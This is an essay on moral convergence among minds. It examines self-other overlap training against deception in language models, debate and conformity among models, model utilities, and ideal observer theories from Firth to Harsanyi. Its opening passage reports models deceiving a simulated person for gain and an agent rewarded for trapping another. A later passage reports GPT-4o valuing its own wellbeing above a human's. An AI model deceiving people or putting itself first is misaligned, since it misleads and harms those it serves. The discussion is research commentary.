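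The effect carried over unevenly to new situations. In a story about a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100 per cent to zero in the larger models, but Mistral still deceived Bob almost every time. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives different figures for Mistral in the burglar test, 95.2 per cent before training and 15.9 per cent after, so the starting rate may depend a good deal on details of the set-up.

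Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simple simulated agent that earned a reward for leading another agent into a trap. After overlap training, it behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though it could still earn the reward for deceiving.

### What the training may have taught

A burglar who suggests a room to herself will suggest the one with the valuable object. If training makes the models process the sentence about Bob in the same way, they will tend to name that room to Bob too. The models may have learned only to name the room with the valuable object. Comparing them with models trained directly to do that would help show whether the overlap had any further effect.

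Honesty also doesn't require concern for others. A model that truthfully tells Bob where the silver is helps him rob somebody. Ruth could truthfully answer all of Daniel's questions about the eviction notice and still evict him. Like the experiments on people, this one didn't test whether the simulator would refrain from harming someone for its own gain.

*Artificial Empathy* (2026) takes inspiration from the method but objects that it rests mainly on intuition and works only if researchers correctly locate a model's representations of itself and others. In Gemma, for example, deceptive answers fell by about 91 percentage points, but the first measure of overlap across its layers didn't change. The researchers then measured a different set of layers and found that the gap between self and other had shrunk there. The overlap may well be real, but choosing the measure after seeing the result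 makes it weaker evidence about what caused the honesty.

Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simple and propose testing models that conceal their intentions over long periods. A system that could rewrite itself might also remove the overlap, as the paperclip maximiser would if the overlap led it to make fewer paperclips.

### Playing a selfish person

Having a language model simulate someone is an easier way to change what it does. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model divided money between itself and another player. Without special instructions it gave away 46.4 per cent on average. It gave 49.1 per cent when told to be a generous person and 22.1 per cent when told to be a selfish one.

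Simulation clearly changes what the model does here, but in a way that doesn't support Pearce's argument. The model does what the simulated person would do, which may be bad for everyone else. For example, a model simulating Ruth on the day she timed her notice would presumably time it just as well. Pearce's argument requires a simulator that responds to a person's suffering by helping.

Language models don't play roles perfectly. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday problems with four possible actions, each expressing a different value, such as security or achievement. When asked which action fitted a named value, four models were right 88.7 per cent of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to act as someone who held that value, and the largest drop was 6.6 per cent. The researchers call this role-play resistance, but the models'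 choices may instead have been realistic, since a person who values achievement sometimes stays at home with a sick child.

### The same values, different verdicts

Huang and colleagues also let ten models, five American and five Chinese, choose freely among the actions. The problems came from 3,000 posts on Reddit, a discussion website. The researchers counted how often each model chose each of ten values. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models. Between pairs of people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

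The measure exaggerates this agreement, which resembles what Pearce and Hare predicted. Two models could choose benevolence equally often without ever choosing it for the same problem. The comparison with people is also uneven. Chance affected the people's profiles much more because each person answered about 110 questions, while most of the models answered 15,000.

The average profile of the 47 people had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' average. The models therefore seem to have agreed on something close to the average human ranking of these values, while individual people vary around that average in different ways. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found a similar pattern in the reasons that people and models give for their moral judgements. People and models shared nine of the ten most common values, but people drew on a wider range.

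Models disagree much more over particular hard cases. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used the 1,000 posts that had most divided human commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Pairs of models gave separate verdicts and, if they disagreed, read each other's reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds.

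| Pair of models | Agreed at once | Agreed after discussion | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 50% | about 40% | about 10% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% |

### Argument or conformity

Discussion settled most of the disagreements, but some models changed their verdicts far more often than others. In discussions between GPT and Gemini, GPT changed its first verdict in six of the 1,000 cases and Gemini in 412. One possible explanation is that GPT had the better arguments.

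The researchers then had the models answer in turn, so the second read the first one's verdict and reasons before giving its own. When Claude went first, GPT's first verdict agreed with Claude's nearly 90 per cent of the time. In the earlier debates, GPT had given its verdict before reading Claude's reasons, and it changed that verdict in about 3 per cent of cases. The quality of an argument doesn't depend on whether its reader has already given a verdict, so much of GPT's agreement probably came from something else. When GPT went first, Claude agreed with its opening verdict only about 40 per cent of the time, less often than when the two answered separately.

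When three models took turns, they agreed on almost every case, but the order of speaking affected their verdicts. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, the group judged the person who had written the post not to be at fault more than 70 per cent of the time. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Telling pairs of models to value agreement as much as correctness didn't help them agree. They changed their verdicts more often, but apparently they sometimes swapped positions.

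Some evidence suggests that the models persuaded each other. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the values the two models cited rose by 30 to 60 per cent, compared with 6 to 17 per cent in debates that never reached agreement. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's appeals to personal boundaries and autonomy. But a model that changes its verdict has to write a new justification, so it may have adopted its opponent's values to explain the change rather than changed its verdict because of them.

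*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) measured conformity more directly, by how often a model stopped placing most of its confidence in its first answer after a group discussion. Four of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, did so less often when they had one ally than when everyone else disagreed with them. This suggests that social pressure played a role, though the ally's arguments could also explain the difference.

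A group can also move to a position that none of its members held at first. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of the same model discuss dilemmas like the ones Cima gave to offenders. After six rounds, each copy privately rated how acceptable the harm was, from 1 to 7. Across six models, discussion raised the odds of a more accepting rating by about 80 per cent in personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge. It made no significant difference in impersonal ones, such as the trolley switch.

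The copies had the same training, so none of them could have told the others a fact they had not learned. Longer reasoning may have changed their judgments, but two of the six models already reason at length before answering, and these shifted as well. Human groups also become more accepting of such harms. According to the researchers, people do so because they give more weight to the consequences, whereas the models either gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. People and models can move towards the same conclusion for different reasons, and they might disagree again if the case changed.

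### Do abler models want the same things?

If greater understanding led minds to agree, more capable models should have more similar preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Utility Engineering* that they do. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and used these choices to calculate each model's utility for each outcome. Models that scored higher on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning had more similar utilities.

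Part of this trend could come from noise. Mazeika and colleagues also found that smaller models choose less consistently. Suppose the underlying preferences of any two models correlate at 0.8. If noise accounts for half the variation in each model's measured utilities, the measured correlation will be about 0.4. If noise accounts for 5% of the variation, the measured correlation will be about 0.76. The more capable models would then look much more alike even if their underlying preferences were no closer.

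Some of the preferences also don't seem like ones a wiser mind would hold. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Within each company's range, the larger and more capable models gave answers further from the human ones. This is compatible with Mazeika's result, since models could become more like each other while becoming less like people. But it weakens the case for taking agreement among models as a sign that they are approaching a morality that humans share. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that even the same model's moral judgements could shift with the language in which the question was asked.

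### Taking the moral writing out

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that more capable models become more alike because they learn from overlapping text, though they didn't test this. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds that the models have similar designs, learn the same basic task of predicting words, and then receive similar training in how to respond to users. Moral convergence requires different starting points, and models trained on much of the same text don't have fully separate ones, so agreement among ten of them doesn't amount to ten independent judgments.

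*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) found that even base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained in how to respond, contain moral judgements. Studying base models instead may therefore not solve the problem. The study used an algorithm that searches, without human labels, for the set of answers that fits together best. Those answers matched standard collections of moral judgements better than ordinary chatbots' answers did. Petersen, who hoped that coherence would lead machines to ethics, might welcome this result, but the algorithm found coherence among judgements that the models had presumably absorbed from people.

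For a stricter test, researchers would train a series of increasingly capable models on text with no moral content. They would then describe unfamiliar creatures to the models, including how the creatures form bonds and react to separation, and ask whether a company should capture the creatures for labour. If reasoning alone leads to ethics, the more capable models should increasingly agree that the company shouldn't, and their reason should be concern for the creatures rather than the risk of rebellion. Telling an existing model to ignore its ethical views is no substitute, because the instruction doesn't remove what the model has learned.

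Moral content would be hard to remove from the training data because it is nearly everywhere. Researchers could easily remove sermons and philosophy books, but they would also have to remove novels, court reports, obituaries and restaurant reviews in which customers complain of being cheated. Even words like "bully" and "thief" carry a judgement. A model trained on what remained would learn very little about what people go through, so it would fail to represent other minds before anyone could test its motives. If researchers kept these texts, the model would learn people's moral judgements of bullies along with how bullies behave.

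Researchers could instead vary the moral content by giving one set of models accounts of an invented practice by writers who approve of it, and another set accounts of the same facts by writers who condemn it. If the more capable models in both sets reached the same verdict, the accounts alone could not explain their agreement. But both sets would still have been trained on other writing about cruelty, and their verdicts might come from that.

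## Ideal observers: would minds that had lived through every life agree?

Every real judge, human or artificial, starts with opinions it picked up somewhere, so two judges may agree only because they picked up the same ones. Philosophers have tried to get around this by imagining a better judge. Even if Pearce and Hare are right that anyone who fully simulates another person's life will care about it, two judges who had simulated every life perfectly might still disagree about whether Ruth should evict Daniel.

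### Firth's six traits

The American philosopher Roderick Firth described such a judge in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his theory, to call an act right is roughly to say that any ideal observer would approve of it. Firth didn't claim that ideal observers exist. They are a standard, like the "reasonable person" whom courts imagine when they decide whether someone was careless. He gave the observer six traits:

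1. He is omniscient about non-moral facts. He knows what is in Daniel's bank account and what will happen to everybody if Ruth evicts him. Firth left out moral facts because he was trying to explain what rightness is, and an observer who already knew what was right would make the explanation circular.
2. He is omnipercipient, which means that he imagines all these facts, and the consequences of every possible act, as vividly as if he were seeing them, and all at the same time.
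3. He is disinterested. He may want tenants to have homes, but he has no wish that concerns Daniel in particular.
4. He is dispassionate in the same sense. He doesn't love Ruth's mother or resent Martin.
5. He is consistent, so he reacts in the same way to cases that are alike.
6. In all other respects he is a normal human being.

The first two traits make him a perfect simulator, and the next two leave him with no personal stake, as Adam Smith wanted for a spectator. Jason Kawall counts Hare's archangel as a version of this figure.

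The theory needs the sixth trait because a mind could know and picture everything, favour nobody, and still have no reaction at all. Firth's observer approves and disapproves because he has the feelings of a normal person, except those directed at individuals. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that an ideal judge has to be passionate, since passion supplies the motive to act. Firth could accept much of this, because his observer can still have a general horror of suffering.

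The traits remove Martin's attachment to his own mother, but not the principle behind his verdict. One observer might approve of people who put their parents before their tenants, whoever the parents and tenants are. Another might think the two should count equally. Neither observer favors a particular person, so both are disinterested and dispassionate.

### Living the lives one after another

C. I. Lewis had suggested a method that an ordinary person could at least attempt. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), he proposed judging as though you would have to live through the lives of everyone affected, one after another. Ruth would imagine living Daniel's next year, then his daughter's, her mother's, Martin's and her own. She would then ask whether she preferred the whole series with the eviction or without it. (Imagining an equal chance of being each person is a different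 exercise, because there she would get only one of the lives.)

This makes it hard to dismiss Daniel's year as someone else's problem. It also turns a conflict between people into a choice about one very long life, as Hare later tried to do. But people disagree about such choices even when the life is their own. One person would accept a dreadful year in return for twenty slightly better ones, and another would refuse. If Ruth and Martin differ in this way, they can both imagine the same series perfectly and still choose differently.

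Lewis also thought that the value of a life depends on how its parts fit together, so a life that starts badly and ends well may be better than the same experiences in reverse. That is plausible for one person. But applied to a series of strangers, it oddly implies that Ruth's verdict could depend on whether she put Daniel's bad year at the beginning or the end, even though that order has nothing to do with Daniel.

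### Brandt and the Hopi birds

Richard Brandt, who defended his own ideal observer theory in the 1950s, objected that two observers with all of Firth's traits could react differently because they started with different attitudes. He had in mind a case from his fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona, whose children sometimes caught birds, tied strings to their legs and played with them so roughly that the birds died. Brandt objected to this treatment, though Hopi adults generally didn't.

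He looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference, such as that birds felt nothing or that a bird which died this way got some reward. He found none, and if anything the Hopi thought of animals as closer to humans than white Americans did. He concluded that there was a basic difference in attitude.

Pearce would say that both sides had at most a faint idea of the bird's terror, and that anyone who felt it fully would take the string away. Brandt's fieldwork can't rule this out, since nobody involved had shared the bird's experience. But it is evidence against the more ordinary hope that people disagree about cruelty only because some have the facts wrong.

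If ideal observers could disagree, the theory faces a dilemma. Firth could say that anyone who approves of the bird game isn't normal. All ideal observers would then condemn it, but only because he had excluded those who don't. Their perfect knowledge of birds would have played no part in the agreement. Or he could say that what is right for each person is whatever an ideal observer with that person's starting attitudes would approve of, but that is relativism, which he wanted to avoid.

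Firth could also keep his definition and accept the consequence. An act is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, and wrong only if every one would disapprove, so when their reactions differ it is neither. The more often the observers disagree, the fewer acts are right or wrong. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory as a good account of what people are arguing about when they disagree. Brandt and a Hopi father would both be making claims about how the same observers would react. That seems right, but people can argue about the same question even if it has no answer.

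### Michael Smith's rational agents

The philosopher Michael Smith tried to get agreement without appealing to normal human feelings. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he replaced the observer with a fully rational agent, who has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes using imagination properly and making one's desires coherent and unified. Smith claimed that the desires of all such agents would converge.

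He also claimed that nobody would have any reason to do anything unless every possible rational being would end up wanting the same things. If two rational people could end up wanting different things, each would want what she wants only because of how she happened to start out, and he thought that such an arbitrary desire couldn't justify anything. As Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, agreement among everyone alive wouldn't be enough, because even if all actual people wanted nothing but pleasure, their agreement could still be an accident.

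This seems to require that all rational beings like the same ice cream. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (David Sobel, 1999) describes how Smith avoids this implication. (This is not the Sobel who wrote about Hare's archangels.) Smith prefers beer to wine, but he agrees that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a good wine bar. So people with different tastes can still agree about what to do in each other's circumstances, provided that tastes count as part of those circumstances.

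Sobel points out that this works for tastes but not for ideals, a distinction he takes from Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. He opposes cruelty, and wants not to be cruel even if he comes to desire it. To converge fully, Smith's agents would have to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and share all the ideals. Some people treat dressing fashionably as a taste and others as an ideal. Martin's devotion to his mother is an ideal if he wants to keep looking after her even if he stops caring about her.

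We might also find agreement only because we describe it vaguely. For example, perhaps all rational agents want to live a good life. Sobel calls this a thin convergence. It wouldn't resolve the disagreement between Ruth and Martin, because both already want to live a good life.

### What past agreement is worth

Smith's main evidence was that, historically, moral arguments have often ended in agreement, even when the two sides had seemed immovable for a time. He thought the best explanation was that people were discovering moral truths by reasoning. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* discusses the same argument as a defence of moral realism.

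Sobel replies that much of the agreement had other causes. Many of the successful arguments contained mistakes. They often addressed people who were in no position to object, or who already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing, and some succeeded because the speaker was persuasive. A great many relied on religious authority. Smith would need historical cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of the facts and good reasoning. Agreement among all actual humans would not help either, "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters".

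*Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends Smith by comparing desires with a priori beliefs, such as those of mathematics, which people can support by reflection alone. Thinkers try to bring these beliefs into reflective equilibrium by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit. According to the post, we have as much reason to expect everyone's desires to converge through this process as to expect everyone's a priori beliefs to. But the comparison can also lower our confidence in a priori beliefs. Yudkowsky's imaginary gambler, who expected fewer red balls after each red one, was also coherent, and reflection alone would not have changed his mind.

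Thirty years later, Smith concluded that his defence of convergence had failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after the utilitarian Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each studies the other's premises carefully and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. Both end up with coherent beliefs and desires, but only Shinger's are utilitarian. To say which of them reasoned badly, we would need to know whose premises deserved belief, which requires already knowing what is worth wanting. In 1994 Smith had said that people who fail to converge are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now thinks he could not define these faults without assuming what is worth wanting.

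Smith has since turned to the idea of an agent, which he thinks sets its own standard of success. Just as a good parasite is one that is good at living off its host, a good agent is one that is good at finding out about the world and getting what it wants there. Smith believes that moral obligations for all reflective agents follow from this. In other work he has argued that an ideal agent would want not to interfere with others, and to help them keep and use the capacities that make them agents. The parasite example suggests a problem, because a parasite can be excellent of its kind without helping its host. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that knew all about the world and got its paperclips would seem to be an excellent agent, so Smith has to show what it lacks.

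### Caligula

Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who wants as much suffering as possible, is a problem for Smith as well as Petersen. Caligula has no false beliefs, his desires all fit together, and unlike Hortense, he never has to plot against his future self.

He is also close to being one of Firth's observers. We can suppose he knows every non-moral fact, pictures every victim vividly and is perfectly consistent. His aim mentions no individuals, so he can be disinterested, and he can pursue it without hating anyone in particular. He lacks only the sixth trait, being normal. So if Firth's observers would all condemn torture, it would be because they are normal, since the five traits that make them well informed and fair are not enough.

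Caligula can even grant the motivation step, that each agony he simulates gives him some desire to stop it. His ideal may still outweigh that desire, just as a surgeon's wish to save a leg outweighs her wish to spare the patient the pain of the operation. Pearce could answer, as with the sadist, that agony felt at full strength would outweigh the ideal, but that is only a prediction.

Sharon Street, who invented Hortense, calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics". In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she accepts that a coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. She thinks this sounds worse than it is because readers picture the Roman emperor, who presumably had ordinary human wants and would have been wrong by his own standards to torture people. A creature whose whole outlook supported torture would be stranger than anyone in history, and the rest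 of us would have every reason to stop it. If Street is right, Smith's claim about all possible agents is false, though human beings might still converge. Shinger and Shcanlon make even that doubtful, since both are human and neither wants to hurt anybody.

### Two lives in two orders

The observers discussed so far all knew every life and still differed. In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati asked whether a single mind could know every life. They were criticising the theory that what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you had full information about the lives open to you. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Rosati mentions the choice between a religious life and a secular one, and between a life in the arts and one in business. An ideal observer needs the same knowledge about everybody's life, so the objection applies to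 him too.

Only someone who knows no other way of life can know what some lives are like to live. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) gives the example of an Amish person who has never learned what the wider society has to offer. A judge who has already lived as a stockbroker can milk the cows and sing the hymns, but she can't learn what it is like to do these things having never known anything else.

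Suppose a judge has to compare the lives of two women. Agnes enters a convent at sixteen and never doubts that God hears her. Vera is a surgeon at a children's hospital and believes that death is the end. The judge lives both lives from beginning to end and remembers the first during the second.

| Order | The first life | The second life | Which she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes, then Vera | She is at peace and sure that God hears her | Each child she loses feels like a betrayal by the God she trusted | Agnes's |
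| Vera, then Agnes | She is proud of her work and accepts the deaths as bad luck | She says the prayers without believing them and thinks of the children she could be operating on | Vera's |

Two judges could therefore go through the same two lives, forget nothing, and rank them in opposite ways without either making a mistake. But each has experienced only the first life as the person who lived it did. The judge who began with Agnes knows what Vera's job would be like for a disappointed nun, not what it is like for Vera.

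More lives make this worse, since even ten can come in 3,628,800 different orders. Averaging the verdicts from every order would treat the lives equally, but each life would come first in only a tenth of the orders. With a hundred lives, in 99 per cent of the orders the judge would reach the convent with memories Agnes never had, so the average would mostly reflect what the convent is like for other people.

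Firth's observer pictures everything at once rather than in order. But then he has Vera's disbelief in mind at the same moment as Agnes's certainty, and he can hardly be certain himself. Reviewing Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) explains its version of the objection with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Someone able to appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality left on which to base a preference. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's similar remark that the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

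Perhaps the judge could live as Agnes, forget it all, live as Vera, and then get both sets of memories back. *Against utilitarianism*, gwern's LessWrong summary of the debate, calls this an amnesia agent. The judge would then experience each life as the woman living it does. But she would still have to compare the two lives from memory, and remembering certainty, like remembering the pain of labour, is different from feeling it. If she is a believer when she makes the comparison, she will probably think that Agnes got it right.

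Rosati also objects that even if a fully informed judge is possible, a person may not care about its advice. Norlin illustrates this with a woman who keeps telling her friends about their faults. Her ideal adviser has the empathy to know how this feels to them, and so wants her to stop. If she has no empathy herself, she may care about this advice no more than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-loving version of herself would order. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, says such theories were attractive partly because they tied a person's good to her own motives, so that it didn't seem alien to her. They lose that advantage if the adviser has become a very different person through learning.

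### Copies instead of a sequence

Norlin notes that Rosati's objection shows that trying to imagine an ideal adviser leads to vexing problems, but doesn't prove that such an adviser is impossible. He suggests that "full information" could mean everything a person is capable of knowing. The philosopher Anton Tupa, whom gwern discusses, argues that the judge needn't take up the viewpoint of a life, because she could assess it well from accurate descriptions. This may work, but a judge who relies on descriptions is using a predictive model, so this reply gives up the idea that minds would come to agree by sharing experiences.

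A commenter on gwern's summary argues that we should not expect a judge to rank every pair of lives. The word "bald" is useful even though some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. If some well-informed versions of you prefer the convent and others the hospital, perhaps neither life is better. Another commenter compares a day spent reading a good book with a day spent being beaten up by angry baboons. Judges would probably prefer the book whatever the order of their experiences, so they could agree on that comparison and still leave Agnes and Vera unranked.

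The best reply, though, is to change the procedure so that the lives are not lived one after another. A mind that could copy itself could make one copy for each life, let each copy forget who it had been, and collect their reports afterwards. No copy would remember another's life, so order could not affect their reports.

But the copy who lived as Agnes and the copy who lived as Vera might each report that she had wanted nothing more. A judge would have to put the two reports on one scale, which neither copy can supply. She would also have to decide how to weigh either woman's contentment if it depended on a false belief about God. A judge who began with Brandt's attitudes may interpret the reports differently from one who began with a Hopi parent's. Copying removes disagreement that comes from the order of experience, but not the disagreement that Brandt found.

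### Extrapolated volition and simulated histories

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want under better conditions. He begins with a person who wants a diamond and may take one of two boxes. She picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense she wants box B, and a helpful machine would give it to her. Yudkowsky extends this to people's values, proposing that the machine work out what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and "had grown up farther together".

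He doesn't assume that people's extrapolated wishes would agree. The machine acts only where they do, and it should require less agreement to refrain from an action than to take it. He calls it "spread" when the machine can't predict where a person's reflection would lead, and "muddle" when her wishes contradict each other. Too much of either is a reason not to act. So if the wiser versions of Ruth and Martin still disagreed about Daniel, the machine would leave the decision to them. This avoids Firth's dilemma, but it means the machine does nothing about disputes that reflection doesn't settle.

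The result also depends on how the machine extrapolates. People who grow up farther together may come to agree because they have heard the same arguments, or because opinions spread between neighbours, as Hume described. If they grew up apart, they might reason equally well and still disagree. The order problem applies here too, since someone who reads Singer before Scanlon may reach different conclusions than if she had read Scanlon first.

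One could look for moral convergence by simulating human history a thousand times, changing accidents such as which empires fell and which prophets found followers. If 990 of the histories ended in the same morality, that would be better evidence of convergence than Smith's single history, in which every culture could influence its neighbours. It would still be evidence only about human beings. And if accurate simulations of people are conscious, the experiment would make people suffer through the wars and famines of a thousand histories, and the resulting morality might well condemn it for that.

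Before trusting any of these procedures, we might ask why a person's improved reactions should count for more than her actual ones. The philosopher David Enoch, whom *Against utilitarianism* quotes, compares improving them to checking a watch's batteries. You check the batteries because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever your watch showed, you wouldn't have that reason. Someone who thinks that improved reactions track independent moral facts can therefore explain why she improves them, but someone who thinks that these reactions make things right or wrong needs another explanation.

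Joe Carlsmith takes up the second view in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He imagines sending out a ghostly copy of himself to explore the world and other possible lives. The ghost can make more copies, until there is a civilisation of them thinking on his behalf. But such a process can be set up in many ways, which may give different answers. Asking the idealised self which process to trust doesn't help, because one must already have chosen a process to know which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to decide what to value rather than discover it.

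Suppose Martin sends out two ghosts. One reads moral philosophy for a thousand years and concludes that his mother matters no more than anyone else's. The other spends the time nursing the dying and comes back more devoted to her than ever. Each can explain how the other went wrong, so Martin still has to decide what to do about the building.

### Convergence that is accurate and motivating

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies these worries to the long-term future. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might change once AI overtakes human abilities. It had argued in an earlier essay that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether people would find that range by reflecting. It calls this WAM-convergence, meaning that most people with power come to an accurate view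 of what is good and are motivated by it. They must also want whatever is in fact best. A woman who wants to help the poor doesn't qualify if she would go on helping them in the same way after learning that something else was better.

One argument for optimism is that people already agree health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought answers that these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good for people, will build hospitals, and so will someone who thinks satisfied preferences are what counts. But with far greater powers, the hedonist may want to create beings in uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the other person would consider nearly worthless.

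People have also not reflected for very long. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from one spot in different directions. After ten metres they are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may not be. However, long reflection drives people apart only if nothing pulls their views together. If two people take steps of equal length in random directions, the typical distance between them after n steps is √(2n), which is about 14 steps after 100 and about 141 after 10,000. But if better arguments carry each of them a tenth of the way towards the same view before every step, the distance levels off at about three steps, however long they walk.

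Forethought doubts that past moral progress is evidence of such a pull. We are products of the history that led to modern values, so naturally we approve of them. Liberal values may have spread because of industrial economies or pressure from powerful countries. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president had a revelation after years of pressure from the US government. Many past victims also won their rights by protesting. Chickens can't protest, and digital minds might not if their designers made them enjoy servitude.

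Advanced AI would help people reflect, perhaps by letting each person run billions of simulations of herself reflecting for millions of years from different starting points. Forethought expects this to remove many errors of fact and logic, but not to settle which starting point or method of reflection to use. People may also ignore the results. For example, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you learned that, after countless years of thought, you would no longer give their interests special importance.

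The central argument has two cases. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, they may well be so alien that people who learn them aren't moved by them. Or, if moral beliefs always motivate, people may avoid learning the facts, as they avoid lectures on how much they should give to charity. If there are no such facts, people have little reason to expect reflection to lead them to exactly the same views. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Forethought calls these free parameters, and argues that two people would be extremely unlikely to agree on all of them by chance.

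This is a much stricter test than Ruth's decision. Two people could disagree forever about the best possible use of a galaxy and still agree that children shouldn't torment birds.

Forethought concludes that WAM-convergence is unlikely, without giving it a probability, but it does estimate the value of the future. William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, had written that if humanity survives, the expected value of its future is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent after encountering some of the essay's arguments, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent. Much of the increase comes from the possibility that people who disagree could trade.

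The essay also compares three situations: almost no convergence between minds with different preferences, convergence among humans but not with aliens or AIs, and convergence among a good share of humans, aliens and AIs. Forethought considers the second less plausible than people usually think, because shared human preferences are too weak to determine so many parameters, whereas strong arguments or the felt quality of good experiences might lead any mind to the same views. It recommends acting mainly as if the third were true, because our efforts would achieve more in that case. This is a reason to bet on broad convergence, but it doesn't make broad convergence more likely. The doubts about the second situation weaken Street's and Yudkowsky's more modest hopes, which both rest on what humans have in common.

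### Trading instead of agreeing

Minds that never agree could still get most of what they want by dividing resources. Suppose most people want an ordinary sort of utopia, while a small group wants the greatest total happiness. The majority could have the Milky Way and the small group the other reachable galaxies. Forethought thinks this could work even if perhaps as few as one person in a million held the correct moral view and cared about it. Such a division would work badly between groups who both want as many resources as possible for different purposes. Two groups who agree that worship matters most, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

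Greater wealth might make people more generous in these bargains, because another billion does little for someone who is already very rich. The evidence so far gives little support for this. Forethought calculates that the world's billionaires, who together hold about $16 trillion, could earn $800 billion a year but give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income.

Trade also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over his resources. She can do this without sharing his values, as long as she has an accurate idea of what he couldn't bear to see.

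## Harsanyi and Rawls: the same act of imagination, different principles

Alice can threaten Bob because she knows that she is not the one who cares about animals. People would bargain differently if they did not know whose wishes they would have. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both built theories on this idea. They ask you to choose as though you did not know which of the affected people you will be, which Rawls called choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Ruth cannot favour herself from behind the veil, but people who use it can still disagree. Harsanyi concluded that we should maximise people's average utility, while Rawls concluded that we should make the worst-off people as well off as possible.

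### An equal chance of being anyone

C. I. Lewis asked a judge to live every life in turn. Harsanyi's impartial observer, whom he introduced in 1953 and returned to in a book of 1977, will live only one life and has an equal chance of getting each. If he becomes Daniel, he gets Daniel's tastes and character as well as his bank balance, as Hare also required. The observer then picks the arrangement with the highest expected utility. With n people, he has a 1/n chance of being each of them, so his calculation is:

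value of x = [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)] / n

Here u₁(x) is the utility of living as the first person under arrangement x, and so on. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's 1955 description of the result as the "arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society".

Suppose Ruth, Martin and Daniel could run the building under one of two plans. The first makes Ruth and Martin comfortable and ruins Daniel, while the second gives all three a decent life. The numbers measure how well each life goes.

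| Plan | Ruth, Martin, Daniel | Mean | Worst-off | Mean of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 10, 1 | 7 | 1 | 2.44 |
| Second | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.45 |

If these numbers are utilities, Harsanyi's observer prefers the first plan, by 7 to 6. Someone who looks only at the worst-off person prefers the second, by 6 to 1. Both may have imagined Daniel's ruin equally well. We will use the last column later, when we ask what utilities measure.

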